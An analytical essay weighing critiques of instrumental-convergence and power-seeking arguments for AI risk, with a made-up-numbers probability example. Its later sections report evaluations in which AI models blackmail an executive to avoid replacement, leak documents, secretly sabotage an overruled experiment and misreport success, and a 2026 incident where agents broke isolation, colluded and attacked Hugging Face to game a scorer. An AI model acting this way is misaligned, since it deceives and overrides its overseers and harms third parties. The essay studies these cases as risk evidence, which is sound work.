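The argument only partly succeeds against Bostrom. He and Omohundro argue that machines will want to survive because survival is useful for most goals, not because animals want to survive. The essayist describes this reasoning fairly and even grants that it needs no emotions, so suggesting that anthropomorphism makes it attractive doesn't show where it goes wrong.

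The chess program is a better objection. A program that considers only moves on a board doesn't consider being unplugged, so it has no reason to prevent that. Bostrom's argument therefore applies only to an agent that has goals beyond a single task and understands how shutdown would affect them. Sharadin similarly demands that defenders show AI systems will have unlimited goals.

The essayist replies that designers should give AI systems only conditional, time-limited goals, and might add a rule that sets the reward to zero if a system resists shutdown. That may be good advice, but it doesn't show what training will produce. Designers rewarded the agent described earlier for opening chests, but it learned to value keys.

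The essayist also writes that today's language models respond only when someone queries them, which no longer describes AI agents well. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, more than a thousand OpenAI agents set up an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them broke out of the test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, said in an interview that the agents did many things for "broad, opportunistic, instrumental convergence-type reasons", such as improving their internet infrastructure because it might help later. But some of them also sacrificed their own environments to pass information to others, which is not much like HAL's behaviour, so the incident is better evidence for a tendency to acquire useful capabilities than for a drive to survive.

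The essayist still warns that self-replicating systems could escape human control and evolve, and suggests that they should probably be banned. In one test, the AI model Claude blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The essayist regards this as role-play, because the scenario strongly hinted at blackmail, but accepts that role-play equivalent to deception is reason enough not to give such agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

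*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the thesis as implying that superintelligent agents will "do everything they can" to achieve their instrumental goals, and objects that evolved agents such as humans have no single overriding goal. Thorstad similarly says that he values other things besides money. But the paper's version of the thesis is much stronger than Bostrom's formal statement, which is only that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these instrumental goals.

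No blog, newsletter or social media post has come to light in which a named writer clearly cites Gallow, Thorstad, Sharadin or Southan as having refuted AI risk. This is only weak evidence that none exist, since social media posts are hard to search and people often repeat a claim without naming the paper it came from. Machine Brief's article remains the only fairly clear case of a critique being retold as a debunking, and even there the link to Thorstad is an inference.

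Forum readers of Gallow's draft mostly argued with it. One, who admitted reading only the abstract, asked whether his three biases wouldn't imply biases towards self-preservation and resource acquisition, which would make his conclusion seem wrong. Gallow began his reply by explaining that he used "bias" in a weak sense. Another reader was inclined to accept his conclusion but not his argument, because real agents probably value similar worlds similarly. They thought the best objection was to the idea of a randomly selected goal itself. Neither reader took the paper to show that AI is safe.

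### Turner's qualifications are not retractions

Turner has criticised the use of his own theorem, sometimes more sharply than the philosophers do. A commentator could easily present this as an admission that the theorem itself was wrong.

In notes on his follow-up paper with Tadepalli, Turner says that focusing on optimal policies is a misleading way to think about alignment. He says the first paper relies heavily on the mistaken idea that a trained agent is trying to get reward. In modern training, reward is a signal that changes the system's internal settings. A system rewarded for fetching coffee might come to want coffee, reward, or something else that happened to produce the right behaviour. Turner has added disclaimers about this to the first paper.

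In the same notes, Turner says he is proud of that paper and thinks it was well written within its scope. He recommends the sequel, which doesn't assume optimal agents, as a better way of "communicating concerns about power-seeking" to machine learning researchers. This suggests that he doesn't consider the concerns baseless. He has become less worried, however. In September 2024, he wrote that he no longer felt "that doomy" about the technical problem of alignment, and that most of the risk he still saw came from misuse. But it would be wrong to report that he has found an error in his proof, because his doubts are about whether its assumptions fit real systems.

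*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) criticises several arguments for existential risk, but dropping the first three words of its title turns it into a rejection of the risk itself. Pablo Stafforini's website has an abstract of the post, labelled as AI-generated, that avoids this mistake. It focuses on a "counting argument" for deceptive AI, which says that training will probably produce a deceiver because far more possible goals would lead a system to fake good behaviour during training than to behave well sincerely. According to the abstract, this argument provides "approximately zero evidence" that ordinary training methods will eventually become unsafe by themselves. This claim undercuts the case for deception without showing that deception won't occur.

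The abstract also lists risks that "remain concerning", including deliberately building agentic systems, using AI to automate economic decisions, misuse by states, and the centralisation of power. The first is a large exception because AI companies now build agents on purpose. The machine-written abstract is far more careful here than Machine Brief's headline.

Its policy advice goes further, suggesting that people can rely more on learning from experiments, that being able to interpret AI systems in the worst case is less crucial, and that AI systems are easier to use as tools. Justifying this advice requires both showing that an argument for deception fails and giving some reason to think that deception is unlikely or that experiments would reveal it in time.

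Turner later wrote an essay disputing the claim that instrumental convergence is a fact about reality and has nothing to do with "AI psychology", by which he means anything that affects how an AI chooses its actions. Rob Bensinger had given a detailed version of this claim. Suppose we picked a random plan from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious goal, such as quickly developing software emulations of human brains. Bensinger thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, even though nobody designed it to do harm.

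Turner replies that this is a claim about most successful plans, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. He also argues that we can't use either claim to predict what an AI will do unless we know how it chooses between plans. How much success an AI would have to give up to act safely depends on the world, but whether it would give that up depends on the AI. An honest system might reject a dangerous plan and keep looking for a safer one, even if the safer one was less likely to work.

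Near the start of the essay, Turner says he is not arguing that transformative AI is safe to build, or that such systems won't tend to choose dangerous plans. Commenters seem to have understood this. One accepted that the choice of plan depends on the AI in principle, but doubted that this settled much in practice. The commenter gave the example of a door between two containers of gas. Someone could in principle open and shut it so precisely that more than 55 per cent of the particles ended up on one side. But we can explain why this won't happen by noting that very few arrangements of the particles are so uneven. The commenter suggested that the large number of dangerous plans might explain the danger from AI in the same way.

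This is a reasonable reply, though it depends on whether training is more like someone casually closing the door or like a device built to sort the particles, which the commenter didn't claim to know. Turner answered that how much psychology matters depends on the task and on how much less successful a safe approach would be, and suggested that the two of them might agree about this.

Another LessWrong user called Turner's point "basically true" and then offered a new argument for concern. The user suggested that the same reality that makes dangerous plans so common probably also influences what kind of agent we get. This is a good way to respond to an undercutting objection, because the user accepted that the original inference had a gap and tried to fill it, without claiming that Turner had disproved the danger or missed the point.

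### A reply to Amodei

The opposite mistake is to treat a limited criticism as an attempted refutation and then object that it refutes nothing. One example is a LessWrong discussion of *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei says that predictions that AI will inevitably destroy humanity rest on the idea of misaligned power-seeking, and that they mistake a vague argument about incentives for "definitive proof". He says one of the argument's hidden assumptions is that AI models must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found them much more psychologically complex.

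A commenter replied that instrumental convergence describes important facts about the world and helps explain economics, biology, computer security and many human conflicts. The commenter added that current AI systems may not behave this way, but that this "isn't at all a refutation" of convergence in systems that are actually powerful.

Amodei had not said that it was. He criticised claims of inevitability and proof, then gave what he called a "more moderate and more robust version" of how power-seeking could be a real risk. A second commenter pointed out the misreading, writing that Amodei could accept that AI systems will have incentives to seek power while denying that those incentives must become the strongest influence on what they do. The first commenter then revised the complaint, saying that Amodei and others call their view moderate when they have failed to learn a general lesson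 about how the world works.

The first reply wasn't entirely misdirected, because besides finding a gap in an argument, Amodei says that what researchers see in practice has diverged from the simple theoretical model. This is evidence against one of the argument's premises, at least for current models, and it is reasonable to answer that we may learn little about much stronger systems from weaker ones. The commenter also made an argument that didn't depend on the misreading. The commenter claimed that an AI with no tendency to seek power won't be powerful enough to do what people want from it, and that even if someone built one that was, someone else could fairly easily build a stronger system that did seek power.

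The second commenter answered with the example of an AI that writes software. It might recognise that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a program, and still just write the program, because its training has shaped it to write code, not to do whatever makes it most likely that the code will exist. In Thorstad's terms, Goal Realization would be true of this system but Goal Pursuit would not. The first commenter didn't think it mattered that someone could build such a system, because the advantages of choosing whatever works best are clearest where competition is fierce and the rewards are very large.

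By this point their disagreement had shifted from what Amodei had claimed to what training and competition will produce. The second commenter added that the argument about shaped behaviour wasn't strong enough on its own to justify the risk of building an artificial general intelligence.

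## How far a successful critique should lower belief in AI risk

Suppose Thorstad, Gallow and the other critics are right about everything they argue. People who retell their critiques as debunkings conclude from this that AI risk is unfounded. Whether that conclusion is reasonable depends on how much of someone's belief in the risk came from instrumental convergence.

### An example with made-up numbers

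A formula for working this out comes from a paper on a different problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what to make of a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Such a report, they point out, gives only the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. A reader also has to allow for the possibility that the argument is flawed:

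$$P(C)=s\,p_1+(1-s)\,p_0$$

Here $P(C)$ is the overall chance of catastrophe, $s$ is the chance that the argument is sound, $p_1$ is the chance of catastrophe if it is sound, and $p_0$ is the chance of catastrophe if it isn't. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is flawed. Then the overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

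Ord and his coauthors were mainly worried about arguments that something is safe, such as those about particle colliders, but the formula also works for arguments that something is dangerous. They note that doubts about an argument lower a very high estimate, just as they raise a very low one.

Now let the catastrophe be the permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI systems, and let $s$ be the chance that the argument from instrumental convergence is sound, meaning here that it gives as much support as its defenders say. (Philosophers usually define "sound" more strictly.) The numbers that follow are illustrative and not based on measurements.

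Suppose the probability that humanity loses control of its future is 0.9 if the argument is sound and, on other grounds, 0.2 if it is not. Someone who thinks the argument has an even chance of being sound should then put the total probability at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If a critique lowers their estimate of that chance to 0.1, the total falls to 0.27. If it lowers the estimate to zero, the total falls to 0.2, which is much lower than 0.55 but still alarming.

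A second person agrees about everything except the other grounds, which they think are worth only 0.01.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Total if other grounds give 0.2 | Total if other grounds give 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.455 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.099 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Before the critique, these two people might hardly have noticed that they disagreed. Once both give up the argument, one thinks catastrophe is twenty times as likely as the other does. They disagree about how strong the other reasons to expect catastrophe are, and criticising the argument can't settle that.

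How far belief in AI risk should fall also depends on how much the critique changes someone's view of the power-seeking theorem. People who never thought the theorem revealed much about real systems, including Turner, have little reason to change their minds when a philosopher criticises it. Few readers should lower their confidence in the criticised argument to zero, because Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, and critics make mistakes too. There is no comparable count of retractions for philosophy, but Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on biomedical journals, that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They add that this is a lower bound on serious flaws, since many never lead to a retraction.

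The example assumes that the critique does not change the 0.2, which is right for a critique that only undercuts. A rebuttal would lower that number too, as would discovering that the "other grounds" depended on instrumental convergence.

### When a debunking reading is nearly right

For the second person, "AI risk is unfounded" is not much of an exaggeration. Their position deserves a better defence than the word "myth".

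An argument for lowering belief a lot might start from the fact that nothing has ever permanently disempowered humanity. The claim that AI systems will do so also depends on many steps. Carlsmith's version has six, and if each had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability of all six would be less than 2 per cent. On this view, we should start by thinking the claim unlikely and change our minds only if someone gives us a good reason. Thorstad says that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a strong claim and should have "a correspondingly strong argument". If the best arguments fail, we should return to thinking disempowerment unlikely. Someone who is also persuaded by his criticism of the argument from rapid self-improvement has lost both of the main reasons for concern.

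A defender can also question the 0.2 itself. Much of what people offer as separate evidence may tacitly rely on instrumental convergence. For instance, someone who argues that training will give AI systems bad goals still has to explain why such systems would try to take over rather than just work badly. The usual explanation is that power helps with almost any goal. If the argument depends on that explanation, listing bad training as a separate ground counts instrumental convergence twice.

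This position is coherent, and the point about counting twice is good. But the principle that strong claims need strong arguments supports it less than it might seem to.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as a strong argument. In a LessWrong discussion, Jason appears to have written, in *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?*, that there was "so far neither a strong theoretical nor empirical basis for power-seeking". One reader had been ready to show the post to curious laypeople until it turned, in the reader's view, from compelling informal arguments to "demanding formal proof". Thorstad doesn't demand a proof, and nobody should. An informal argument that gives good reason to think a disaster is 20 per cent likely is a good reason to worry, even though it doesn't establish that the disaster will happen.

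Thorstad applies the standard to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the claim that there is a one-in-ten chance of some agent pursuing power that far is much weaker, so it needs less support. The principle also doesn't set a starting probability. Multiplying six even chances gives under 2 per cent, while multiplying six chances of 80 per cent gives about 26 per cent. People have no record of building machines more capable than themselves that they could use to choose between these figures.

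The standard for believing that something will happen is different from the standard for taking precautions against it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle in its title, roughly that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned against launching it, without large statistical trials to support their warning. The paper argues that people who manage risks often have to rely on imprecise and contested expert judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice.

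One obvious objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone could get us to do almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That wouldn't persuade the critics, since those probabilities are part of what they doubt. But even the second person in the example ended up at 0.01. Most people wouldn't board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing, and it is ten million times the one-in-a-billion risk that Ord and colleagues discuss.

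A probability of 0.01 doesn't justify every precaution. A ban on AI research would cost far more than paying some people to study how AI systems behave, and Thorstad can still ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. But that is a question about priorities, which people also ask about risks they believe in.

### Reasons for concern that don't need random goals

The first person's 0.2 needs a basis, which could come from three routes to disaster that don't require power to be useful for most of the goals an AI system could have.

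The simplest risk is misuse, where a person supplies the harmful goal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. The model sent investors a figure that the founder's lawyer hadn't approved, then deleted the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder at his request. It refused only when he wanted it to rewrite the board minutes. This fraud is far less serious than a catastrophe, but someone with worse intentions would also need only a capable system that did as they asked.

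Then there are goals that a system learns in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that gaining power often leads to useful results, which trainers reward. Penalising it whenever they notice it might teach a system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching. This is a claim about what one kind of training rewards, so it doesn't matter how most possible goals would turn out. (The same section of the paper also appeals to instrumental convergence, so its case as a whole isn't independent.)

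The third route is competition between developers. A company that expects a rival to release a product first has a reason to test its own product less and to give its agents more freedom sooner. Competition makes people more likely to deploy a system whose goals they haven't checked, though it doesn't give the system dangerous goals. It therefore adds risk mainly by making the other two routes more dangerous.

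How much these routes add depends on how independent they are. Ord and colleagues note that a second argument leaves less room for error if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have an even chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in four, but two arguments that share a bad premise will fail together. Misuse is the route most clearly independent of instrumental convergence, but it fits the conclusion in the example least well, because a dictator who uses AI to stay in power is not an AI system disempowering humanity. Misuse should therefore count fully if "AI risk" means any catastrophe involving AI, and much less if it means a takeover by machines.

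### Blackmail in a fictional company

Goals learned in training are the easiest of these to study by experiment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) called the theoretical case for power-seeking "relatively strong" and the empirical evidence "weak", citing a few demonstrations in toy environments but no convincing real-world example. Since then, the philosophers have made the theoretical case look weaker, while the evidence about behaviour has grown.

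Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes 2025 experiments on 16 language models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that monitored email at a fictional company. Alex learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it with another model, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In the main version, Alex also had instructions to promote American interests, while the company was moving towards a more global outlook. The researchers deliberately closed off other ways to stop the replacement. For example, other employees had already failed to change the executive's mind, and nobody could reach the chief executive in time.

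The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and GPT-4o in 15. Llama 4 Maverick did so in none, but a small change to the prompt raised its rate to 12 per cent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, so the opportunity alone was not enough to cause the blackmail.

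In another of the experiments, the researchers tested Claude Opus 4 with eight goals, arranged in four opposing pairs, and gave it an opportunity to leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared its goal. It leaked them at least some of the time with every goal, which resembles instrumental convergence. But the rate ranged from 2 per cent, when its goal was to put ethical principles first, to 84 per cent, when its goal was individual autonomy. If a model's behaviour varies this much with its goal, knowing only that it has some goal tells us little about what it will do, which is close to what Gallow and Tarsney argue.

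The researchers also wrote the scenario so that leaking would help with whichever goal the model had. In Thorstad's terms, they assumed Goal Realization and tested whether Goal Pursuit followed, which it sometimes did. In its main espionage experiment, Anthropic made clear to the models that leaking would gain them no influence in the company, so the leaks there were disobedient but weren't attempts to gain power.

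The blackmail results are a bigger problem for Thorstad's reply to the argument from misalignment, which relies on how well language models understand morality. Models often acknowledged that an action was wrong before taking it. Grok 3 Beta called using the affair "risky and unethical" before deciding that the circumstances justified it. GPT-4o, the model that gave Thorstad good moral reasons for not infecting people with tumours, committed blackmail in 15 of its 100 runs. It never did so in a version where it faced replacement but had no assigned goal. This suggests that what a model says about a hypothetical case doesn't reliably predict how it will act when it has a task and tools.

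### Were the models playing a part?

Perhaps the models were just continuing a story. Their training data includes a lot of fiction about machines that resist being switched off, and an inbox containing one secret affair and one deadline closely resembles a fictional plot. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* had already made the similar point that language models might express a desire for power merely because their training data contains similar text.

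Anthropic tested one version of this by telling Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asking it to think about which before it acted. In 107 of the 500 runs, it said the situation was real, and it blackmailed the executive in 59 of them (55.1 per cent). In 324 runs, it said it was in an evaluation, and it blackmailed the executive in 21 of them (6.5 per cent). In the remaining runs, it didn't say.

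The model blackmailed less when it suspected a test, which makes it less likely that it was performing for its testers. It could still have been role-playing in another way. A model that was fully in character might say the situation was real because its character would think so, and then do what the character would do. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

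According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the same test, with no blackmail. In a longer account, Anthropic reports that one small set of training conversations, in which Claude advised users about ethical dilemmas, was enough to reduce the rate of misbehaviour to zero. This is surprising because Claude wasn't acting as an agent in those conversations. These results are better evidence for Thorstad's optimism about moral learning than his exchange with GPT-4o, and they also support his complaint that counting possible goals ignores what training does. But this is only one test, and Anthropic knew exactly what it measured when it trained the later models.

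Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in newer models and found some. In one scenario, an AI agent at a fictional research project objects to an experiment that would alter a model's ability to report on itself, and the project's leader overrules the agent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced an important file with zeros, reported that everything had gone well, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions. One other model, Kimi K2.6, interfered secretly once. The remaining ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although all ten sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team.

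Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking, because they were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario against particular models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, so there is little sign that suspicion explains the interference, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Its conduct also doesn't fit the usual story about power-seeking very well, because it secretly acted against a decision it disagreed with rather than gathering resources or trying to survive. Such conduct would be a serious problem in a powerful system whether or not instrumental convergence is true.

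### The breach at Hugging Face

None of this harmed anyone outside the simulations, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face took place on a real company's computers. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days.

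OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, each of which required an agent to break into a program by using one particular flaw. Through an oversight, many of the exercises were impossible, perhaps 30 to 40 per cent by their designers' estimate. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack.

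METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. They believed that a scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated. They broke into another company to get around this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up.

The role-play objection is weaker here because nobody had written a scene with a villain in it, and the intrusion was real whatever the agents thought they were doing. They recognised that it was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group and generally tended to help their peers. Some of this may have a fairly ordinary explanation. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have taken each other's messages as instructions. METR's agreement with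 OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. At least one agent refused to take part, and a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong quoted its reasoning, in which it called another agent's activity malicious.

The Hugging Face breach is also weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it may appear, even though the agents acquired capabilities that might help them later. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Almost all of them were trying to pass the same kind of test, so their goals hardly differed. The breach is therefore evidence of one learned tendency, to get a passing score by whatever means were available, and doesn't show how common such tendencies are among possible agents. It also doesn't show how far these agents would have gone, because METR didn't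 investigate whether they would have done something worse.

The investigation had limits that make the details of this account less certain, but they give no reason to doubt that the attack happened. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. The investigators say that these agents made errors, and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where it notes otherwise. Someone in the same LessWrong discussion complained that these terms were far too restrictive, and that accident investigators should have full access and editorial independence.

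This evidence belongs with the other grounds in the formula. It doesn't fix the theorems, and it doesn't answer Thorstad's objection either, because no agent in these cases tried to disempower humanity. Suppose, again with a made-up number, that someone thinks behaviour like this is twice as likely if AI systems will eventually disempower humanity as it is if they won't. Then the evidence doubles the odds. The person who had 0.2 left after the critique should move to about 0.33, and the person who had 0.01 to just under 0.02.

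A sceptic could reply that today's agents would misbehave like this in either case, so the odds shouldn't change at all. That would be reasonable, but it is a claim about why AI systems behave as they do, and checking it means studying them. It therefore doesn't support Machine Brief's advice not to "chase shadows". Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can still want to know why 700 agents attacked a company to improve their test scores.

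## The same errors in overselling and in debunking

Thorstad and other critics object that people claim too much for the power-seeking theorems. Machine Brief then claimed too much for what is probably Thorstad's critique. It is tempting to call these the same mistake in opposite directions, and up to a point they are. Four changes of meaning can occur in either:

- Scope: a finding about one model or one argument becomes a finding about all of them.
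- Strength: "tends to" becomes "will", or "not established" becomes "false".
- Subject: a claim about goals in a model becomes a claim about real AI systems.
- Consequence: a research finding becomes policy advice.

### Most reward functions or most models

The clearest change of scope on the overselling side comes from the EA Crux Project, an online wiki about AI risk. A table at the top of its entry on instrumental convergence rates the theoretical foundation as "Strong", on the grounds that formal proofs by Turner and colleagues "demonstrate optimal policies seek power in most MDPs". (MDPs are Markov decision processes, the kind of model those proofs use.)

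Turner and colleagues start from a single MDP that meets certain conditions and compare reward functions within it, so "most" in their theorems refers to those reward functions, not to MDPs. To make a claim about most MDPs, they would have needed a way of counting MDPs and an estimate of how many meet the conditions, and they offer neither. They do say that suitable symmetries exist in "many" environments where the agent can be shut down, which is a weaker claim.

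If an agent can choose between shutdown and three rooms, staying on is best in 18 of the 24 arrangements of the rewards. With only one room, staying on is best in one of the two arrangements, so there is no tendency either way. If we replace shutdown with Thorstad's Dreamland and make it large enough, counting sheep is best in most arrangements. All three cases are MDPs, and the theorem doesn't establish which kind is more common.

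The wiki entry states the result correctly further down, where it says Turner proved power-seeking optimal "for most reward functions" given certain environmental symmetries. A research report on the same wiki repeats the phrase "most MDPs", but the two pages share a sentence, so they are better counted as one case.

Machine Brief makes the same kind of error in debunking when it claims that "each defense" of instrumental convergence fails. Thorstad had examined one informal argument and one theorem, and his "none" referred to the leading defences he explored, not to every defence. The wiki similarly took Turner's "most", which referred to reward functions, and applied it to models. Specialists make such mistakes too. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner criticises people who apply "most" to plans instead of goals, and admits that it took him a while to notice the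 difference himself.

### Validation and myth

The wiki's research report also describes the theorem as "Mathematical validation of Omohundro-Bostrom hypothesis", which overstates the result. The theorem gives the hypothesis some support, because one version of the hypothesis holds under stated assumptions, but "validation" suggests that the question is settled.

Calling the thesis a "myth" treats the question as settled against it. Tarsney's conclusion doesn't settle the question either way, since he finds some truth in the thesis but doubts how much it can predict.

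A milder example comes from *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, by Rose Hadshar of the research group AI Impacts. She writes that Krakovna and Kramar show that agents which learn a goal "are likely to engage in power-seeking". Their paper's title claims only that power-seeking "can be probable" for trained agents, which leaves room for cases where it isn't.

Machine Brief's "myth" is further from its source than the wiki's "validation" is. The wiki exaggerated support that exists, but Machine Brief needed evidence against the thesis to justify "myth," and Thorstad offers very little.

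### Agents in a model and agents in the world

Hadshar writes that researchers have formally proved that instrumental convergence "holds for various kinds of AI systems". The proofs are about mathematical agents, but the phrase "kinds of AI systems" makes these agents sound like products that have been built and tested. In the next sentence, she correctly describes the first result as one about Markov decision processes.

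The word "power-seeking" also changes meaning. Hadshar adopts Carlsmith's definition, under which power-seeking means active efforts by an AI system to gain and keep power in ways its designers didn't intend, because of problems with its objectives. In the model that Turner and colleagues use, an agent seeks power whenever it moves to a state from which it could do better on average across many goals, even if its designers wanted it to. So the theorems don't directly support a claim about power-seeking in Hadshar's sense.

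Her overall verdict is much more careful than that sentence. She called the empirical evidence of power-seeking weak, and the evidence for existential risk as a whole "concerning but inconclusive". She wrote that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it doesn't exist. She also noted that she had interviewed only six researchers, none of them sceptical of existential risk from AI. Someone could distort her review by quoting only the half about proofs to oversell the risk, or only the half about weak evidence to debunk it, especially if they didn't mention that she was describing the evidence available in 2023.

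The EA Crux Project changes the subject more plainly. One of its tables lists evidence for each of the goals on which AI systems supposedly converge. For resource acquisition, the "Empirical Evidence" column includes the statement that power-seeking is "proved optimal" for most reward functions. This is a proof about a model rather than an observation, and it doesn't mention resources.

Machine Brief comes closest to the debunking version in its opening summary, which says that the missing evidence for instrumental convergence is "questioning the real threat AI poses". Thorstad found gaps in arguments about AI systems, which is different from finding that the systems are harmless. The match is loose, though, because Machine Brief never mentions a model. In an exact match, a writer would cite Gallow's imaginary agent with random desires to show that real AI systems won't seek resources, but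 no such case has come to light.

### From a finding to a policy

Jason, who doubts the stronger claims about power-seeking, describes the change of consequence on the overselling side. He says people sometimes use arguments for power-seeking to put AI on the worst of four levels of safety, "So dangerous that no one can use it safely", and he calls this a key pillar of the argument for slowing or stopping AI development. He puts AI on the second level himself and says he is arguing only against the extreme view. His account is second-hand, though, and concerns arguments for power-seeking in general, which people can make without exaggerating a theorem.

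The EA Crux Project provides a more direct example. Its entry on instrumental convergence has a table of responses to the risk, which rates the effectiveness of pausing AI development until someone solves alignment as "High", "if implemented". The table has no column for the downsides of a pause. The example is weaker, though, because rating a policy as effective is not the same as recommending it.

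Machine Brief does advise its readers to work on other problems and not to "chase shadows", so this is the one change that the debunking example shows more clearly than the overselling one. Both cases lack the same kind of premises, since neither a theorem about optimal agents nor a gap in an argument contains any information about how much a policy costs or what else the money could do.

### What the authors' own wording invites

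*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* is a fairly careful title, because it limits the claim to optimal policies and includes the word "tend". But it omits the conditions on the environment, which wouldn't fit in a short title, and it doesn't show that "power" has a technical meaning. In their introduction, Turner and colleagues say they make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

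They are less guarded in their discussion section, where they ask readers to consider "a hypothetical intelligent real-world agent" that its designers might want to switch off. They write that agents that maximise average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture that very patient optimal agents would usually gather resources at everyone else's expense.

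Turner and colleagues label this a conjecture, and soon afterwards they warn that their results don't prove anything about superintelligent AI. But in a few lines they have moved from a model to the world, and from keeping options open to taking things from others. Thorstad complains that they do so "without extended argument". This passage encourages readers to make the same shift more than any other part of the paper does. The EA Crux Project lists the theorem as evidence about resource acquisition, which treats as proved what Turner and colleagues only conjectured. It is unknown whether the project's writer had this passage in mind.

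Each critic's wording makes a different change easy. Thorstad's 2024 title, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, exactly describes an undercutting critique, and his 2026 title is neutral, so the word "myth" can't have come from either. But he ends the 2026 paper by discussing policy and the relative appeal of other causes, which makes a change of consequence easy. Gallow makes a change of strength easy by calling the thesis "mostly false", which his results don't establish.

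Almost all the risk of misreading Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* comes from its title, since he lists the existential dangers that do worry him before he explains which arguments he rejects. Authors can prevent some misreadings, but Turner and colleagues, like Thorstad, did print the qualifications that the wiki and Machine Brief left out.

### Where the comparison breaks down

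There are too few cases to show which error is more common. The overselling cases are a few loose phrases in Hadshar's review, several errors on one wiki, and a doubtful third case, the You On AI Encyclopedia, which credits Carlsmith and Turner with having "formalized power-seeking" as something that emerges from optimisation "under broad conditions". Turner and colleagues claim "broad applicability" for their main result, so the phrase is hard to fault as a description of their paper. It fits Carlsmith less well, since he gives an argument in ordinary premises. The only debunking case is Machine Brief.

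This doesn't mean overselling is two or three times as common, because nobody has drawn a representative sample of retellings. Overselling is also easier to find, since a writer who wants the authority of a proof will usually cite it, whereas Machine Brief cited nothing. Some retellings make neither mistake. For example, a short summary of the forum post *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* says that instrumental convergence "may only weakly hold" or may not apply to the goals that advanced AI will likely have.

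The writers differ too. Hadshar is a named researcher who overstated a few results in a careful review. The nearest counterpart among the critics is Thorstad, whose summary of Gallow is slightly more general than Gallow's proofs. The wiki and Machine Brief pages are unsigned. Named sceptics with large audiences tend to make their own arguments. The essayist at Human Progress, for instance, compares AI development to animal domestication, because designers let only the friendly and obedient systems "reproduce". Whether or not that argument is good, it isn't a distorted version of Thorstad's.

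No readership figures are available for any of these retellings. Strong claims about what AI wants reach powerful people. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling political and business leaders at Davos that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". The essay is sceptical of such stories and presumably has many readers too. But there is no sign that Harari was relying on Turner's theorem, so we can't infer from his audience how far exaggerated versions of the theorem have spread.

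Correcting the two errors would also weaken Machine Brief's argument more than the EA Crux Project's. The EA Crux Project could change "most MDPs" to "most reward functions in suitable models" and keep most of its case for concern, because it also cites experiments in which AI models resisted shutdown or deceived their testers. If Machine Brief changed "myth" to "not yet established", nothing would support its advice about shadows.

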